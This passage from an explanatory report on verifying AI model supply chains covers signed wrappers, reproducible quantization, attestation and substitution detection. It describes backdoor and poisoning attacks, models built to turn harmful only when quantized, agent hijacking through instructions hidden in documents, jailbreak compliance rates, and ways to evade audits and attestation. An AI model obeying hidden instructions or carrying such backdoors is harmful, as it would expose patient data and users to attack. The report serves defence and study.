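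*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this gap. It uses a wrapper script, which prepares prompts for the model and formats its answers, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two hashes, one computed from the marker and a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. Each time the wrapper runs, it recomputes both hashes, and if they match the stored ones, it changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Someone who reads only the settings file finds two strings that look meaningless, and the weights are exactly as their publisher released them.

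For safety, the experimental version of the attack only added a visible banner or disclaimer, or changed the order or formatting of an answer. Arif and colleagues tested the banner attack on 15 models. Without defenses, the altered output appeared in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When signatures covered the weights and packages but not the wrapper or settings, it still appeared in 73% to 82% of cases.

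Partial signing surprisingly reduced the rate, even though it doesn't examine the files that carry the attack. Arif and colleagues attribute such differences to how the output was displayed, parsed or filtered, and they classify partial signing as failing to block the attack. The attack is less practical than it first appears, because the wrapper needs the secret key while it runs, so the attacker has to get that key onto the victim's system. A real attacker might prefer a simpler method, but the signature would have the same gap.

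Arif and colleagues argue from logic, not from an experiment, that signing the entire bundle, including the wrapper and settings, and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack. This is true if the user expects the original publisher's signature, because an attacker who repackages Meta's model with a malicious wrapper can't sign the result as Meta. But if the user accepts the repackager as the signer, the attacker can sign the whole bundle, including the malicious wrapper.

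Full signing is inconvenient because people often edit these files. If the hospital rewrites a prompt template to suit its radiologists, the publisher's signature no longer matches the folder. The hospital can then review its edited version, sign the complete folder itself and run only folders with its own signature. This is better than excluding templates from the check, which would again let someone change them undetected.

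The timing of the check also matters. Kliukovkin's design for KServe verifies a model once, when the system starts. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the files afterward, and some restarts would load the altered files without a new check. Arif and colleagues built a filter that instead compares the wrapper with a trusted hash at the time of use, which added less than 0.5% to response time.

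### Harmful weights signed in good faith

In the remaining case, the signature is valid, but the model was already compromised when the publisher signed it. In October 2024, news reports said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of its AI models. A company that failed to notice such interference, or that unknowingly trained on poisoned data, would sign the finished model as usual, and the signature would pass every check. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells publishers to combine signing with rigorous testing.

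The signature does make it easier to respond once someone discovers the problem. If the company learns in May that its March release contains a backdoor, it can publish the hashes of the affected files, and a hospital with good records can check within minutes whether it runs one of them. A hospital that runs a quantized copy, with the weights stored at lower precision to save memory, will find no match because its file has a different hash.

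## Quantized copies of signed models

Quantization lets people run large models on small machines. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. The popular Q4_K_M format uses just under five bits per weight, which shrinks the model to about 5 GB, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

Developers often leave this conversion to others. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face in the "k-quant" formats of llama.cpp, a free program for running models. The conversion takes some computing power, so a third party commonly does it once and uploads several sizes for everyone else. Many people rely on these copies. Over one year, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found 152,137 internet addresses running Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. That count excludes machines that the public couldn't reach over the internet.

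If the hospital verifies Meta's signature on a Llama model but then runs a 5 GB quantized copy downloaded from a volunteer's page, it has not verified the file it is running.

### How quantization works

In a typical 4-bit format, the software divides the weights into blocks of 32. It gives each block a minimum and a scale, and replaces each weight with a code from 0 to 15. When the model runs, the program recovers an approximate weight:

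weight ≈ minimum + scale × code

If a block has a minimum of −0.30 and a scale of 0.05, its 16 codes cover the values from −0.30 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.11 gets code 8, and the model then computes with 0.10. Eight blocks make up a superblock of 256 weights, and the software also compresses each superblock's scales and minimums.

The hard part is choosing the scale. The software tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total rounding error. It can also count errors on some weights more heavily than on others. To do this, it uses an importance matrix, a file of statistics that somebody collects by running the model on sample text.

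### Rebuilding a copy from the original

Unlike training, quantization produces the same file every time if the same program runs on the same machine. An outsider could therefore check a volunteer's quantized copy by quantizing the original again and comparing hashes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether publishers of GGUF files disclose enough for others to rebuild those files bit for bit. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed.

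The count of zero reflects poor records. GGUF has no field for the build environment (the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings), so no file could have passed based on its metadata alone. The model cards could have supplied these details, but only 19 named the llama.cpp release and none described the full environment. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for as many as 148 repositories, so the zero is weak evidence of how many files an outsider could rebuild by guessing the missing details.

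Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files, two from each of four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. One file in each pair was in Q4_K_M and the other was in an 8-bit format. Using only the instructions in the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight. After they supplied two settings missing from the cards, they reproduced seven on x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers.

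One missing setting was the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of a model. This publisher had kept some parts of three of the models at higher precision, although the label Q4_K_M suggests four bits throughout. A checker can copy these choices from the file's header.

The other was floating-point contraction, which affects how a processor calculates a × b + c. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Rounding the product to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while contracting the two steps into one and rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. When two candidate scales are almost tied, a difference like this can change which one the software picks, and the new scale can change the codes in that block.

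The standard build of recent llama.cpp releases contracts these steps on ARM processors, such as those in current Macs, but not on x86, so on x86 the recipe alone was enough for the newer models. On ARM, only five of the eight files matched even with contraction turned off, partly because the two kinds of processor store blocks of zeros differently. The file that failed on both came from an older release, which tailored the quantizer to the processor it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced that file.

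Turning contraction off has almost no effect on model quality. Liu and Tsai quantized one small model in four formats on a Mac and a Linux PC. With standard builds, three of the four files differed between the machines, but with contraction off, all four were identical. In the Q4_K_M format, the setting affected only 0.22% of the weights. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Liu and Tsai measured this change for only one model and one format, but there is no obvious reason to expect a large loss elsewhere. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

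The importance matrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text the publisher used, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the arrays that hold its weights). A publisher who wants others to be able to check a copy therefore has to share the matrix itself.

### How Debian does it

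Better records make it possible to rebuild software identically, as the free operating system Debian shows. According to a figure cited by Liu and Tsai, over 96% of its packages come out identical when the project builds them twice in deliberately different environments. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that in May 2026 Debian began to keep new packages out of its next release if nobody could reproduce them, and to block updates that made an existing package unreproducible.

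In a follow-up message, Gevers allowed for exceptions and distinguished that stress test from a second one, which uses the recorded build environment to recreate the packages Debian ships. Gevers considers the second test the one that matters to users, though some people call it easy. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported a success rate of more than 98% on this second test.

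Debian's 96% and the zero for GGUF are not directly comparable, since the first measures successful rebuilds and the second measures complete records. But Debian saves a file with each package that describes how it was built, and GGUF publishers could do the same. Much of the variation in ordinary software also comes from details such as timestamps, which a build tool can standardize. In quantized models the weights themselves vary, so publishers have to standardize the arithmetic or record how it was done.

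### What the quantizer's signature leaves out

The volunteer could sign the 5 GB copy. The hospital would then have two valid signatures, Meta's on the original and the volunteer's on the copy, but no evidence that the copy was made from the original.

Liu and Tsai propose that the volunteer instead sign a manifest of inputs, with hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix, the recipe, the build environment, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and post signed results to a public log, where the hospital would only have to look up its file. If every honest rebuild gives the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered copy.

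Two less demanding checks are much weaker. The first is to accept small differences between the copy and the rebuild, on the assumption that they come from rounding. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could use this tolerance to hide about two million small random changes in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The second is to look for tampering statistically. Liu and Tsai edited a single row of weights so that the model gave "hot" as the opposite of hot, and none of their three statistical checks detected the edit.

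The other shortcut is to rebuild only a random sample of the file. If someone has altered m of its N superblocks and the checker rebuilds k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered superblock is roughly

1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 are altered, the checker must rebuild about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing. If only one is altered, the checker must rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance, and might as well rebuild all of it.

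The hospital can avoid depending on the volunteer by downloading the signed original and quantizing it on its own server. llama.cpp does this without a graphics card. Some developers also publish their own quantized copies. IBM's *gguf* describes a public pipeline that converts the company's Granite models, lists llama.cpp versions known to work, and tests the converted files before release.

### Models that turn harmful when quantized

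The hospital can protect itself from a dishonest volunteer by doing its own quantizing, but this doesn't protect it from a dishonest developer. Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until an honest person quantizes it. This is possible because rounding discards information, so a well-behaved original and a harmful one can become nearly the same quantized copy.

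The attack worked on three popular models and nine k-quant formats. Compared with the originals, the quantized copies wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often, inserted content of the attacker's choice 85 points more often, and refused harmless requests 30 points more often. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a smaller model and did not get a working attack. They describe that run as preliminary, so it is stronger evidence about the effort involved than about whether the attack works.

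Rebuilding can't catch this attack. The volunteer quantized the model correctly, so every rebuilder gets the same harmful file and reports a match. The developer's signature is valid, and the original model passes a safety test. For each of these checks, the fraction from the first section is 1.

Testing the quantized copy is much more likely to reveal the attack. Quantization is the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess a secret phrase, though the test still has to cover the kind of behavior the attacker planted. A hospital with both files can also compare the two models' answers. *ReQOR* (2026) uses this idea in a defense that repairs the quantized model using the full-precision model as a reference, since the original still behaves well.

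### The file tested and the file run

Even without an attacker, a quantized copy can behave differently from its original. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks. Seven hardly worked, with six solving none of 164 tasks and the other solving six. All seven were small models at the lowest precisions, about two or three bits per weight.

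Patodiya rebuilt five of the broken files from the original weights, and all five matched in every tensor. A public log of rebuilds would have listed them as correct, in the sense that nobody had tampered with them. Most had failed because they were quantized without an importance matrix. A screening test of 15 easy tasks, which took about 30 seconds per file, caught all seven broken files.

A quantized copy can lose some of its safety training while keeping its general quality, which is harder to notice than a broken model. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized copies with higher-precision versions of the same models. In nine of the copies, text quality held steady or improved, but the share of harmful requests refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, whose quality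 score rose by eight points, so a hospital that checked only the quality of its writing would have approved it.

Quantization can also make a model safer. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of another Llama model complied with 35% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), while the original complied with 45%. But when Kaya began a harmful answer on the model's behalf, a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model continued it 24% of the time, compared with 18% for the original. Random changes to the weights, of the same size as the rounding errors, had almost no effect on average, so the particular pattern of errors seems to matter, and the result can't be predicted from the number of bits alone.

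The popular Q4_K_M format had no noticeable effect on either of Kaya's two models, and in Kadadekar's study it never changed the refusal rate by more than three points. The largest drops came from AWQ and GPTQ, two other 4-bit methods. These results are a reason for the hospital to prefer Q4_K_M, but both studies used small models, of at most about seven billion weights, and neither covered medical advice.

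A test report, like a signature, applies only to one exact file. To have good evidence about the 5 GB copy, the hospital has to quantize the model, test the copy, and then record or sign its hash if it passes.

The test should also use the same software and chat template as the hospital's live system. Patodiya tested two copies of a programming model that came without a template, and they solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, the same copies solved 98 and 101.

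## Attestation of training runs, tests and servers

The hospital can trust a test of its 5 GB copy because its own staff quantized the model and ran the test. But it could never afford to retrain a Llama model, it can't rerun an auditor's test if the auditor keeps the questions secret, and it can't look inside a rented server. In each case it has to rely on someone else's account of what happened.

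An attestation makes such an account easier to check because it adds a claim about a process to the signature on a file. For models, the claims that matter are that a checkpoint came from specific code and data, that a test ran on specific weights, and that a server is running specific weights.

### Records of a training run

Software developers already have formats for recording where software came from. With in-toto, each step in a build produces a signed record, and SLSA adds graded levels of assurance. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using in-toto records for models. For the neck-fracture adapter, the trainer would record the versions of the dataset and training script, the software environment, the main settings, the type of processor and the hash of the finished adapter. The trainer would then sign this record through Sigstore. Because the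 record contains the adapter's hash, nobody could pass it off as the record of another file. A second record would cover the release, including whether the files contain code, what scanners found and which tests the publisher ran.

The hospital would place a gate in front of its systems. The gate checks the file format, verifies the signatures and records, scans for malicious code, and then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. Tan and colleagues give the example of a checkpoint that has no known signer and is in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the model starts unexpected programs or contacts outside servers during a trial run in an isolated environment, the gate can block it.

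A gate like this would probably have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, but Tan and colleagues have so far published only the design and a plan for testing it. False alarms may be the main practical problem. Few publishers sign their models, so a strict gate would quarantine nearly everything the hospital wanted, and after releasing fifty harmless models, staff may not check the next one carefully.

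A harmful model can also have a valid training record. Because nobody can repeat a training run exactly, Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only move the problem, since users must now trust whoever attests to the run. An intruder who controls the training machines can plant a backdoor while the software goes on recording the approved code and data, which makes the record false. If someone poisoned the dataset beforehand, the record is accurate but contains the hash of the poisoned data. In both cases, the hospital sees a valid record, just as it would for a safe adapter. Tan and colleagues accept that their gate can't rule out subtle backdoors.

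Accurate records are still useful after someone discovers a problem. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could produce a full list of them. The existing formats would not entirely solve this, because they are designed on the assumption that each file comes from a single parent through a repeatable step. A merged model has several parents, and so does a distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's outputs on a set of examples.

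Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that users should have to trust only the training itself, since outsiders can repeat steps such as data preparation. One way to check the training is to repeat it and see whether the results are statistically similar, although a backdoor that rarely appears might not affect the statistics. Another is to train inside a trusted execution environment, so that the hardware provides evidence of which program ran. As of April 2026, neither method was available at the scale of the largest training runs.

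### How a processor vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment encrypts a program's memory, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter it. A remote user can check which program is inside through a procedure called remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes in general terms. If the hospital rents a server, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

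1. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and its configuration, called a measurement.
2. The hospital sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a report, or quote, that contains the measurement and the random number. It signs with a key that should never leave the machine, and certificates link this key to the manufacturer.
4. The hospital verifies the signature and checks that the random number is the one it sent, so the server can't reuse an old quote.
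5. The hospital compares the measurement with the value it expects, and sends its data only if they match.

The last step has the same weakness as the stranger's Gmail signature. If the hospital gets the expected value from the server's operator, a match shows only that the operator is running the program the operator chose. The hospital can learn more from a match if the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the program and get the same hash. If the weights arrive after the program has started, as they often do, the program has to hash them itself and include the result in a later signed report.

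### Tests that someone else ran

A developer may not want to give an auditor its model's weights, and the auditor may not want to give its test questions to the developer, who could train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment that neither side controls. The environment creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the environment can read them. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

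A user can later connect to a second trusted execution environment that loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the audit. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. The hospital could therefore confirm that the test took place and that the model answering its questions is the one that passed.

The same method could show that a quantized copy came from its original. The environment would do the quantizing and sign the hashes of both versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then audit the smaller copy as an approximation and serve the full model. This is risky because quantization can change how safely a model behaves. Kaya's 4-bit Llama copy complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, so an audit of the copy would have made the original look safer than it was.

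Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. An ordinary processor without the enclave did the same work for $2.61, and a graphics processor (GPU) running the model at higher precision did it for $0.12. Running without a GPU cost about 22 times as much, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that GPUs with built-in support for trusted execution could reduce the overhead to about five times. That seems affordable for an occasional audit but expensive for answering every user's questions.

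Running a weak test in secure hardware doesn't improve it. The poisoned GPT-4o that scored almost as well as the clean version on medical exam questions would have scored the same in an enclave. If the questions are secret, the hospital also can't check whether they cover dangerous drug combinations, so it has to trust the auditor to choose them well.

### Whether a hosted service runs the advertised model

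Suppose the hospital also uses a hosted model for general medical questions that don't involve patient data. Without attestation, the hospital sees only the text that comes back. Large models are expensive to run, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) argues that this gives providers an incentive to substitute a cheaper model without telling customers.

Researchers have developed several ways to detect this from the text alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from commercial services and from reference copies of the same models, then tested whether the two sets differed by more than two sets from a single model would by chance. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a service offers a particular model) for four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Quantizing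 or fine-tuning a model also changes its answers, so the providers weren't necessarily cheating, but they may not have told their customers about such changes.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found stronger evidence of substitution among "shadow APIs". These unofficial resellers offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official service is unavailable, often at a discount, without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. To identify the model behind each endpoint, they compared its answers to a fixed set of queries with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting.

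Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the three services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Other mismatches look less like fraud because the endpoints matched larger or newer models than advertised. One endpoint for GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two for Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

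Errors in the method are unlikely to explain the total. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of them honest. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average. If real services resembled the six test endpoints, passing the fingerprint test would multiply the odds of substitution by about 0.05 (0.05/0.97).

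However, a model that passes an identity test can still give bad answers. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of the MedQA questions correctly, but the versions at all three shadow services answered only about 37% correctly. The fingerprint test still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a hospital that checked only the model's identity would have approved them. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the lower scores.

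The wrong model can also score almost as well as the right one on a test. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 43% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the official GPT-4o mini's 45%. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o mini 14%.

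A provider could make substitution harder to notice by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. The tester runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each of the service's answers is, meaning how improbable the model would have found its words. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

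Honest answers usually score near 0 and rarely above 3. But an honest provider may raise the temperature setting, which makes answers more random and the whole batch more surprising. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Mei and colleagues set the threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. For short answers from one Qwen model, the test raises an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers score above 3.

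They tried the method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short probe. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They also simulated services that sent 10% of requests to a substitute. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in service fees per audit.

The test was worst at detecting substitution by an older release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, it detected this substitution no more than 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. Endpoints that served 4-bit models nearly always passed when the answers were short, so a pass doesn't rule out the safety changes that quantization can cause. The method also requires a local copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-5.

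If a provider cooperates, the tester can run a stricter check in which both sides use the same random seed, which determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such checks from tests of the overall distribution of outputs. Without cooperation, the tester can only sample outputs. Providers can change models after an audit, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* warns that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

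### Attestation on GPUs

With remote attestation, the hospital could learn what the server is running without guessing from text. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends a trusted execution environment from the main processor to the GPU. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the connection between the main processor and the GPU. The user checks a quote from each, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the attestation succeeds. If the attested program also reports the hash of the weights, the hospital can confirm which model is answering.

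The operator shouldn't be able to read the prompts, the answers or the weights, so a hospital might consider sending patient records to such a server. But the hospital would be relying on a design that few outsiders understand well. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by IBM researchers, describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### TEE.fail and stolen attestation keys

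In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the keys that attestation depends on (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Using secondhand equipment, they built a device for under $1,000 that observes the encrypted traffic between the server's processor and memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel machines whose official status was fully trusted and up to date.

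Anyone with such a key can sign a quote for any program, including one that runs without protection. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running AI workloads outside a trusted execution environment, and extracted other secret keys from a protected program on AMD's latest server processors.

The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't fix this on current processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel responded on October 28, 2025 with *TEE.fail* (2025), which repeated its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's response the same day, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations.

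The manufacturers assume that servers are in secure data centers. But many customers use attestation so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has the easiest physical access. An operator who has stolen a key can make an unprotected server pass attestation, so the quote doesn't show that the server is protected.

How much this matters to the hospital depends on who runs the server. A large cloud company has guards, surveillance and a reputation to lose, and an attacker would need to install equipment on a live machine unnoticed. An unknown operator could install it undisturbed in a basement. The hospital therefore needs to know where the server is, but *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026; not the quantization paper of the same name) points out that a standard quote identifies the code but not the location.

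Cloud companies differ in how far they fill this gap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses trusted execution environments, compares the three largest. Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations identify Amazon or Microsoft as the operator. Google's quotes for Intel-based virtual machines did not identify Google, so someone running its published firmware at home could produce a quote that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

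Intel has designed a more general solution, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The data center's operator signs a statement that it owns the machine with a certain identifier. Each quote from that machine contains the identifier, so the user can check it against the statement. The software had not yet shipped when the forum post appeared. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also note that if a dishonest employee removes a machine from the building, its endorsement stays valid until it expires or the operator updates its records.

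Physical security also can't stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated one that extracts the secret behind the attestation key of an older generation of AMD server processors. Tom's Hardware reported on another 2026 attack, Fabricked, which could let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports.

The hospital can depend less on these keys by also testing the service's answers periodically. An operator with a stolen key could forge a quote for the advertised model, but the key would not make another model answer like the advertised one. A test like Mei and colleagues' would probably detect a substitute from a different model family, although an older release of the same model might pass both checks.

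## DeepSeek and trust by country or company of origin

Suppose signatures and attestations prove to the hospital that the weights on its server are the ones DeepSeek released. DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, whose models anyone can download and run. Is the model's origin a reason to reject it?

On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones already in use.

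### What the order bans

DHS issued the order on July 24 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act created a council that reviews public and non-public information about suppliers and recommends which to exclude. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Because some of the evidence may be secret, outsiders can't fully judge how strong it is.

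According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It exempts national security systems. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, for example because removal would disrupt a critical mission. If the 60 days ran from July 24, the deadline passed four weeks before DHS made the order public.

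Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A private hospital could therefore keep its DeepSeek model, but a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would have to remove it. The order may still affect the private hospital through its suppliers. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the order could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose, since a company that sells to both kinds of hospital may not want to maintain two versions of its product.

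Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

### The hosted service and the downloaded weights

Most of the risks that DHS lists concern DeepSeek's own app and servers:

| Concern in the order | DeepSeek's app or hosted service | Weights on the user's own server |
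|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities could obtain data from servers in China | Applies | Doesn't apply if the server sends nothing out |
| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal data | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app | Applies to the app | Doesn't apply |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies |

The ban appears to treat DeepSeek's hosted service and its downloadable weights alike, although DHS evidently knows the difference, because it refers to accounts on "DeepSeek-hosted instances". If an American company builds a tool on downloaded DeepSeek weights and runs it in Ohio, no prompt needs to reach China, but civilian agencies still have to remove the tool. The only listed reason that clearly covers such a tool is that the model might contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

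Some other restrictions are narrower. A Senate bill listed in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* targets the DeepSeek application and successor applications or services from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. In February 2025, South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers over concerns about data collection and leaks. Virginia banned it from state devices and networks the same month. Virginia cited the risk that Beijing could access user data, as well as unencrypted data transmission and weak resistance to harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*.

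Worries about where data goes can apply to a supplier from any country. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 because congressional data might reach unapproved cloud services. In 2025 the House announced that it would introduce Copilot with additional data protections. Running DeepSeek's weights locally would address the same worry at least as well, so any argument against local use has to be about what the model does or might do.

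### How DeepSeek's models performed in government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) in September 2025. It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

The largest differences were in security. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. If the hospital used an agent to sort referral letters, for example, a letter might contain an instruction to email patient records to a stranger. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

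CAISI also tested the models on openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI has a stake in the results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Its instructions were to evaluate models from China and other "adversaries". The differences it reported are too large to dismiss as spin, but comparing one Chinese company with two American ones can't separate the effect of country from that of company.

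CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from a Chinese developer other than DeepSeek. For each situation, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system devised new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models, though not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

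In the 2026 comparison, CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers but tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers had added. This is a fair comparison for a hospital choosing between a local Chinese model and a hosted American one. It is weaker evidence of which country's companies train safer models, because a filter around a model can block requests that the model itself would answer. CAISI warns that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results.

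CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025 and found that its censorship varied with the language of the question. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test when the questions were in Chinese, a rate similar to R1-0528's, but with only 7% in English. Censorship was also minimal in Spanish and Arabic, so someone testing only in English would have missed most of it.

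Results can also go out of date quickly. In the 2025 evaluation, one American model did comparable work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. By May 2026, CAISI found that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation covered capability and cost but not security. It also showed why a developer's own test results need checking. On DeepSeek's benchmarks, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included unpublished tests, and on these V4 Pro matched an American model about eight months old.

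### Insecure code and politically sensitive words

None of these findings suggests that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike, an American security company, came closer to finding something that looks like one. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether irrelevant political words make the code R1 writes less secure.

CrowdStrike ran the open weights of the full R1 model directly, so that any filter in DeepSeek's app or service could not affect the answers. It wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the user, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent every combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, the AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

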